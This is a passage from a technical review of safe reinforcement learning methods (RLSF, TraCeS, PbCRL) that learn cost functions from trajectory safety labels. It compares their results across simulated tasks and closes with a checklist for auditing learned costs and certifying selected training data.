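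A faulty learned cost may not be the only cause. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost was also erratic in Hopper, where it averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of 36.2. It also slightly exceeded the limit in PointCircle2 and CarCircle2.

The simpler model that learns a limit along with the state costs also fits the trajectory label directly, instead of copying it to each state. Policies trained on its costs still exceeded the true limit in five of the eight tasks and averaged a cost of 284 in Hopper. Avoiding copied labels is therefore not enough to beat RLSF on safety, though RLSF was given the true limit.

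### What limits the comparison

RLSF assumes the any-violation rule, but Low and colleagues gave it over-budget labels at checkpoints every 20 steps. If each 20-step segment takes the label of the checkpoint at its end, the first 25 unsafe steps of a trajectory can all fall in segments labelled "safe". Once the total passes 25, every later segment is labelled "unsafe", even if it contains no unsafe steps. A car that exceeds the limit at step 200 and drives safely for the remaining 300 steps would contribute about 300 wrongly labelled steps. Chirra and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their whole-episode experiments, so the two rules couldn't conflict there.

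Low and colleagues gave RLSF the limit of 25 but did not give it to TraCeS. Having the limit is an advantage in principle, but the labels had already allowed for the first 25 violations, and RLSF then allowed a further learned cost of 25. This double allowance could make RLSF too lenient, while the "unsafe" labels on harmless later segments could make it too strict. The results can't separate these effects from the effect of copying.

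TraCeS also needs the designer to specify what share of trajectories should be acceptable. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, setting this share to 0.99 or 0.9 kept the cost at or below 25 in all four tasks tested. At 0.5, the cost exceeded 25 in all four tasks and reached 49.1 in Hopper.

The label counts are also hard to compare. Each method determined which trajectories were labeled and how many, and RLSF drew its candidates from a separate set of test episodes. The counts also exclude the offline recordings on which Low and colleagues pretrained both methods. TraCeS still met the limit in four tasks without this pretraining, when training began with a random estimator.

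Low and colleagues therefore repeated three tasks with a cap on the number of trajectories that TraCeS could have labelled.

| Task | Labelled trajectories, RLSF / TraCeS | Reward, RLSF / TraCeS | Cost, RLSF / TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 3,244 / 3,000 | 41.9 / 40.6 | 1.6 / 15.5 |
| PointCircle2 | 3,422 / 3,000 | 39.9 / 39.9 | 2.6 / 22.2 |
| Walker2d | 15,227 / 10,000 | 2,798 / 2,329 | 0.3 / 20.7 |

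They conclude that TraCeS matches RLSF's reward with slightly fewer labels. That is fair for the PointCircle tasks, but in Walker2d TraCeS had a third fewer labels and earned 17% less reward. RLSF also had a much lower cost in all three tasks without earning less reward, so these results favour RLSF.

However, RLSF already did well on the three tasks. In CarCircle1, TraCeS reached a reward of 15.8 at a cost of 13.3 with 1,000 labelled trajectories, beating RLSF on both measures with less than a seventh of its labels. TraCeS seems more dependable across tasks, while RLSF can be better where copying suits the task.

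RLSF showed the same mix of conservative and unstable behavior when the cost limit was raised to 50. In Ant, its cost was only 4.4 and its reward fell to 1,737, although a looser limit should make more reward possible. In Hopper, its cost averaged 52.7, with a standard deviation of 71.0. TraCeS stayed within the new limit in both tasks, but its reward also fell.

### A later test by another group

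Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) also ran the RLSF code in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, using simulated labels and five seeds. Their method, PbCRL, learns from comparisons between trajectories as well as safety labels. It adds up state costs and pushes the total for an unsafe trajectory a set margin above the limit.

In three speed-limit tasks, RLSF met the limit and earned about 80% of the return that PPO-Lagrangian earned with the true cost. This agrees well with the original results. In the obstacle tasks, RLSF failed as the theory of contamination predicts.

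| Task (cost limit) | Return, true cost | Return, PbCRL | Return, RLSF | True cost of RLSF's policy | Learned cost of RLSF's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 | 23.4 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 89.5 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 20.1 | 80.5 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 | 8.7 | −2.0 | 4.3 | 78.0 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to RLSF overestimating the cost when it learns from labels on whole trajectories. In Goal, the learned cost was eleven times the true cost. The policy's true cost was well below the limit of 20, but its learned cost stayed far above it. The penalty in PPO-Lagrangian therefore kept rising, and the reward had less and less influence on training.

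By contrast, RLSF earned 24.7 in the original Goal experiment, close to the reference, when every step had a label. The limits and set-ups differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the two results support the decision by Chirra and colleagues to use short segments in tasks with small obstacles.

PbCRL had an advantage over RLSF in its training data. Both could make 20,000 queries, but PbCRL used 18,000 of them on trajectories recorded from an agent trained on the true cost. RLSF had to learn from its own policy's trajectories, which in the obstacle tasks were probably unsafe for much of early training. A method that fits summed costs without PbCRL's margin had the opposite problem to RLSF, earning high returns but exceeding the cost limit in five of the six tasks.

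RLSF's results on the speed-limit tasks also depend heavily on the set-up. Li and colleagues used a limit of 20 and measured a cost of 14.5 in HalfCheetah and 13.9 in Walker2d. Low and colleagues used a limit of 25 and measured costs of 0.5 and 0.3.

Li and colleagues then tried the methods on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using a public data set of answers that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

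| Method | Preferred as more helpful | Preferred as more harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no cost | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Safe RLHF (summed costs) | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% |

RLSF did worse than training with no cost, even on harmlessness. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between yes-or-no costs for states and labels for whole answers. This explanation is plausible because a single word is rarely harmful or harmless by itself. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one small model.

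### Wrong labels

To test TraCeS with an unreliable rater, Low and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the checkpoint labels at random, in both directions. Each run used 1,000 labelled trajectories. The table gives the average cost, with the reward in brackets. The cost limit is again 25.

| Wrong labels | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 (2,522) | 18.0 (1,426) | 23.0 (494) | 21.4 (566) |
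| 5% | 15.9 (2,607) | 33.9 (1,344) | 21.0 (469) | 17.8 (544) |
| 10% | 24.4 (2,293) | 27.3 (1,373) | 18.8 (364) | 11.7 (532) |
| 20% | 17.2 (2,346) | 49.0 (1,310) | 25.8 (310) | 27.4 (457) |

With up to 10% wrong labels, only Hopper exceeded the cost limit. At 20%, three of the four tasks exceeded it. Two did so slightly, but Hopper's cost was nearly twice the limit. AntRun's cost stayed close to the limit, but its reward fell by over a third. Low and colleagues explain that noisier predictions make their constraint stricter, which keeps the policy safe but lowers its reward. This fits AntRun better than Hopper, where the cost rose sharply and the reward hardly changed.

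Randomly flipped labels are probably easier to handle than real mistakes. A trajectory's label can change only once, so an isolated wrong label is inconsistent with the labels around it. Someone who overlooks a violation would mislabel a series of checkpoints, and nothing in that trajectory's labels would reveal the mistake.

Copying should in theory tolerate symmetric random flips well. If the two error rates in the earlier formulas for p* are equal and below 1/2, every state stays on the same side of the threshold as it would with a perfect rater. With any-violation labels and enough data, the flips therefore don't change the learned costs. Chirra and colleagues didn't test RLSF with wrong labels, so it is unknown how well this holds for a neural network with limited data.

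### A small test with human labels

Low and colleagues also compared the methods using labels from a human annotator. The HalfCheetah robot had to stay upright for 150 steps. They switched off the ordinary reward, so the policy learned from the safety labels alone. The annotator watched 100 trajectories per seed and labeled a trajectory as a violation if the robot fell. This is an any-violation label for the whole trajectory, so it suits RLSF better than the labels in the main comparison.

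Each method produced three policies, one per seed, and the annotator judged ten new episodes from each policy without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 66.7% of episodes with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF and 33.3% with the simpler model that learns a cost and a limit.

These percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 successes out of 30 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for TraCeS's lead over RLSF would run from about −8 to +41 percentage points, so RLSF could easily be as good or slightly better. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 130 episodes per method.

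The episodes aren't independent either, because they come from only three trained policies per method. The reported averages and standard deviations correspond to 9, 6 and 5 successes for the three TraCeS policies, 6, 5 and 4 for RLSF, and 7, 2 and 1 for the simpler model. Most of TraCeS's lead over RLSF comes from one good policy, and the best policy from the simpler model did better than any from RLSF. Training with more seeds would be more informative than running more episodes with the same policies, and using more annotators would show whether the result depends on one person's judgement.

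## Checking the learned cost and using it to select trajectories

A designer can also use a learned cost to choose training data. The designer uses it to score whole recorded trajectories rather than to penalise single steps, then keeps the trajectories that look safest and trains a policy to imitate them. Haroon and Fleming tested this on 15 simulated tasks, each with a fixed set of recordings. Five tasks have speed limits and a cost limit of 20. The other ten involve steering a robot around hazards and have a cost limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming used the benchmark's own cost function as the rater.

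### Scoring trajectories with copied labels

One of their tests uses nothing but trajectory labels.

1. Draw some trajectories at random and label each by whether its total cost exceeds the limit.
2. Train a classifier on the states in these trajectories, with the trajectory's label as the target for every state.
3. Average the classifier's outputs over each trajectory in the full collection.
4. Keep the trajectories with the best averages and train a policy to reproduce their actions.

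The policy's average cost was within the limit on 11 of the 15 tasks with 50 labelled trajectories, 12 with 100, 11 with 200 and 13 with 400. Imitating every recorded trajectory kept the average cost within the limit on only 2 tasks. Imitating only the truly safe trajectories, which requires labelling every trajectory, did so on 12.

Selecting trajectories requires only a ranking, so it still works despite the two-sided errors in copied over-budget labels. In the earlier example with 100-step trajectories, p* was 0.92 for safe states and 0.74 for unsafe ones. A trajectory with u unsafe steps therefore has an average p* of 0.92 − 0.0018u, which falls with each unsafe step and so ranks trajectories by how many unsafe steps they contain.

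Haroon and Fleming also checked whether the method needs the many labelled states it gets by copying 200 trajectory labels to individual states. When they used a hundredth of the states, the unsafe share of the selected trajectories rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the policies met the limit on 10 tasks instead of 11. This supports their explanation that a few easily separated state features determine safety in these tasks. Numeric labels did not help much either. A network trained on the total costs of the same 200 trajectories selected slightly more unsafe trajectories on average, but its policies met the limit on 12 tasks.

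Ten tasks were within the limit at every label count. The table shows the average cost on the other five.

| Task (limit) | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (20) | 30 | 27 | 50 | 11 |
| Swimmer (20) | 28 | 174 | 21 | 82 |
| PointButton1 (25) | 19 | 28 | 16 | 14 |
| PointButton2 (25) | 31 | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| PointCircle2 (25) | 41 | 22 | 65 | 13 |

More labels don't reliably help here, and the results depend heavily on which trajectories are labeled. Haroon and Fleming measured the overlap between the sets of safe tasks from different label draws, dividing the number of tasks in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.85, but only 0.61 with 100 labels. When they kept the labels fixed and changed only the network's random starting point, the average was 0.95. Someone with only one set of labels can't tell from them which tasks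 will fail.

Copying did much worse in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained detectors to stop a robot arm when it starts to fail. One detector learned from failure labels copied to every time step. Another learned to score the most suspicious step of a failed trajectory higher than that of a successful one, and to separate the steps before and after the apparent start of the failure. Copying the labels reduced balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on failed and successful trajectories, by about 19 percentage points for both robot policies tested. One likely reason is that a detector raises an alarm as soon as a single step's score is too high, so errors at other steps can't cancel out a mistakenly high score.

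### Why averages are more reliable than single scores

Suppose the score of each state has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the error of the average score has a standard deviation of 0.03. Real errors persist across steps because neighbouring states look alike. If they last 50 steps, the trajectory contains about 20 independent errors, and the standard deviation of the average's error is 0.22.

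Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all trajectories equally, but such an error doesn't change their ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error affects states that only some trajectories visit. If the learned cost is too high for the position behind the truck, every drive that spends a long time there ranks too low.

In their main method, Haroon and Fleming train the scores on 1,000 comparisons between 30-step segments. Comparisons constrain only the sums over segments, so the scores of single steps can vary from one network to another. To measure this variation, the researchers took 5,000 recorded steps per task and found each network's top 1%, which would get the most weight in the method described below. Across tasks and pairs of random seeds, the overlap between these lists ranged from 0.39 to 0.92. At 0.39, two lists of 50 steps share 28. Networks trained on the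 true future cost of every step agreed even less, with overlaps of 0.31 to 0.67, so comparisons can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

On nine of the tasks, the researchers also tried other ways of turning state scores into a trajectory score. In the table, a low score means danger.

| Trajectory score | Tasks within the limit (of 9) | Cost, HalfCheetah | Cost, Hopper | Cost, Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
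| Average | 8 | 1 | 33 | 15 |
| Tenth percentile | 8 | 9 | 19.7 | 32 |
| Lowest single score | 4 | 454 | 126 | 40 |

The lowest score fits the any-violation rule most naturally, but it depends on a single state, and the most extreme scores are the least reliable.

### Reweighting single steps

State scores can also guide imitation one step at a time. In advantage-weighted regression, the policy imitates all the recordings, weighting each step by exp(A/β). A is the step's advantage, roughly how much it improves the score, and β controls how much the weights differ. Haroon and Fleming compared learned scores with the true cost of each step and with the true discounted cost from that step onwards. The table gives the resulting policies' costs on six of nine tasks.

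| Task (limit) | Learned scores | Exact step cost | Exact future cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 0 | 235 | 297 |
| Ant (20) | 0 | 169 | 251 |
| Walker2d (20) | 7 | 24 | 50 |
| CarGoal1 (25) | 14.0 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 22.1 | 35.0 | 32.8 |
| PointGoal2 (25) | 50.0 | 83.7 | 73.6 |

Exact step costs gave a policy within the limit on two of the nine tasks, and exact future costs did so on one. Inaccurate learned scores therefore can't be the only problem.

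Haroon and Fleming explain the failure with a corridor of T steps, where the agent chooses a safe or a risky action at each step and its state records only how far it has come. Suppose 20% of the recordings are safe throughout, and the rest contain the safe action 70% of the time. Overall, 76% of the recorded actions are safe. A policy that imitates single steps can't reproduce the all-safe recordings, because nothing in its state shows which kind of recording it is following. If safe actions get W times the weight of risky ones, the policy chooses safely with probability

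0.76W/(0.76W + 0.24).

With W = 20, each step has a 98.4% chance of being safe, but the chance of 100 safe steps in a row is only 21%, and the chance of 1,000 is practically zero. Even with W = 400, the chance of 1,000 safe steps in a row is just 45%. Selecting the all-safe trajectories and imitating them solves this problem at any length. In a related experiment, policies that imitated safe segments, picked out using exact labels, met the limit on only two of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for policies that imitated whole trajectories.

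Reweighting did stay within the cost limit on some tasks. It did so in every version tested in CarGoal1 and in five of 11 versions in PointGoal1. With the most uneven weights tested in PointGoal1, reweighting earned more reward than selecting whole trajectories (10.8 versus 7.5) but left a smaller safety margin, with a cost of 16.4 versus 8.8. When the researchers trained a network on the true costs to predict each action's consequences, reweighting met the limit on five of the nine tasks. These results come from imitating fixed recordings, whereas RLSF and TraCeS let the policy try out its actions during training. Both often kept costs within the limit using a learned cost for each step.

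The same experiments give some support to penalising states near a violation. The exact step cost is 0 until the violation happens, but the learned safety score fell by two to four standard deviations as the violation approached. Haroon and Fleming regard this early drop as useful information, since the learned scores led to lower costs on all nine tasks.

However, the exact future cost also gives early warning, and overall it did no better than the exact step cost. Early warning alone therefore can't explain the learned scores' advantage, and smoothing over similar states may matter more. Some of the low costs also came from policies that barely performed the task. In HalfCheetah, the reward was 544 with the learned scores and 2,721 with the exact step cost. Ant is better evidence, because cost fell from 169 to 0 while reward fell only from 2,929 to 2,293.

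### A certificate for the selected data

The main method trains the scores on comparisons, so the 200 trajectory labels remain available to check the selection. The check limits the share of unsafe trajectories among those selected. Haroon and Fleming allow a share of at most 25% and a probability of at most 10% that a certificate is false.

1. Fix the scores, then draw 200 trajectories at random from the collection and label them.
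2. Select the 15% of all trajectories with the best scores, and count the labelled ones among them and how many of those are unsafe.
3. Suppose that just over 25% of the selection were unsafe, and calculate the probability of finding so few unsafe trajectories among the labelled ones.
4. If this probability is at most 10%, the selection passes. Enlarge it to the best 20% and test again, and so on.
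5. Stop at the first failure and return the last selection that passed. If the first one fails, refuse to issue a certificate.

Step 3 uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite collection without replacement. Suppose the selection has 300 trajectories, 30 of them labelled. If 76 of the 300 were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer among the 30 would be 8%, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be 18%. The selection therefore passes only if at most four of the 30 labelled trajectories are unsafe.

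Testing in a fixed order, as in *Learn then Test* (2021), avoids running many tests until one passes by chance. The procedure can return a selection that is too unsafe only if it wrongly passes the first such selection it reaches, which happens at most 10% of the time. This limit holds even if the scores are bad, although bad scores lead to more refusals.

The 10% limit applies to all draws of 200 labels, including those that end in refusal, so the share of false certificates among those issued can exceed 10%. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each of three sets of scores.

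| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | False certificates among those issued |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | under 1% | 100% |

A certificate is therefore weak evidence on a task where the procedure nearly always refuses to issue one. More labels help only if less than 25% of the best-scoring 15% of trajectories are unsafe. On PointGoal1, the procedure would need about 360 labels to issue a certificate in 90% of draws.

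In the main experiment, the procedure issued certificates on four of the 15 tasks. On the other 11, it returned a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The policies met the cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks. The certificate is stricter than this limit because it counts a trajectory with a cost of 26 as fully unsafe when the limit is 25.

A certificate does not directly guarantee anything about the policy. In Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's cost was 59, nearly three times the limit. A larger selection made using the same scores gave a cost of 15, so the smaller one may have contained too little data to imitate well. In DroneRun, a task from a second benchmark, the policy had no violations, but its reward fell to 42, compared with 383 for a policy that imitated all the trajectories.

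The calibration labels also have to be correct. If the rater overlooks a fifth of unsafe trajectories at random, a selection in which 25% of trajectories are labelled unsafe is really about 31% unsafe. The researchers tested the certificate with errors in the comparisons, but not in these labels.

Training a classifier on all 200 labels leaves none to check it for a certificate. When Haroon and Fleming trained on 100 labels and checked on the other 100, they obtained certificates in 9% of runs, close to the main method's 11%. Certificates therefore don't require comparisons, but some labels have to be kept out of training.

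### A checklist

The following checks start with the one that takes the least effort. The first four can reveal a bad cost function before policy training, but only the last one measures the policy's safety.

1. Predict the labels of held-out trajectories. These should come from the current policy, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on outputs unlike the policy's own may mislead. In language-model experiments, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on an outside benchmark was much worse than accuracy on the training prompts at predicting which reward model would work best.

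A model can classify trajectories accurately and still assign the wrong costs to single states. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, marked the start of each failure in robot recordings by hand. For one robot policy, the detector that was best at ranking whole trajectories from new tasks (AUC 0.70) was the worst at ranking single steps (AUC 0.55), among four detectors trained on trajectory labels. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) attributes a similar gap in image classification to networks that learn to recognise only the easiest positive instances.

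2. Label the states in a small random sample of trajectories. Include different kinds of violation and the safe states just before and after them, and keep these trajectories out of training. Count missed violations as well as missed steps, because the steps within one violation aren't independent. If the cost function catches all of 50 independent violations, the true miss rate could still be about 6%.

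Results should be reported separately for each kind of violation. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward model for a robot that had to open the middle drawer. The model's AUC was 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54 for separating successes from cases where the robot opened the wrong drawer.

State labels can also improve the cost function. Ma and colleagues pretrained a detector on signs of erratic or frozen movement, then fine-tuned it with step labels for about 15% of the training trajectories. For one robot policy, the detector's AUC for steps in new tasks was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the best detector trained on trajectory labels. Another policy showed no such gain. Trajectories used to improve the cost function can't also serve as the audit sample.

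3. Run the cost function on states known to be safe. Held-out safe trajectories supply them under the any-violation rule, but with over-budget labels someone has to check the states. If harmless drives have an average learned cost of 20 and the limit is 25, the cost function leaves little room for useful behaviour.

Safe trajectories can also set an alarm threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest smoothed score in each normal trajectory and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of new normal trajectories exceed it. This guarantee no longer strictly holds if the surroundings or the hardware change. Safe trajectories can't reveal hazards that the learned cost misses, and they seldom contain the most contaminated safe states. Deliberately recording safe trajectories that do contain such states, such as a drive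 that follows a truck and never cuts in, partly fixes the second problem.

4. Retrain with several random seeds and several draws of labelled trajectories. Compare which states get the highest costs and which trajectories the scores select. Disagreement shows where more labels could help, but agreement proves little, since all the networks can learn the same error from the same contaminated labels. In Haroon and Fleming's experiments, the scores for Swimmer agreed most closely across seeds, yet its policy was far over the limit. Agreement was lowest in PointGoal2, where the policy stayed within it.

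5. Measure the true cost of the trained policy in new episodes, using a simulator or close supervision if violations could cause harm. The learned cost can't replace this measurement. Haroon and Fleming ran 100 episodes per policy, and a repeat with 2,000 didn't change which of the 15 tasks counted as safe. But an average over training runs can hide a bad policy. In PointCircle1, three of the five policies had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1, so the policy that will actually be used needs its own test.

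Yes-or-no labels on these episodes can bound how often the policy exceeds the limit, but bounding its average cost requires numeric costs. The test should also record the reward and each kind of violation. When Luo and colleagues trained the robot on the reward model's scores, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points.
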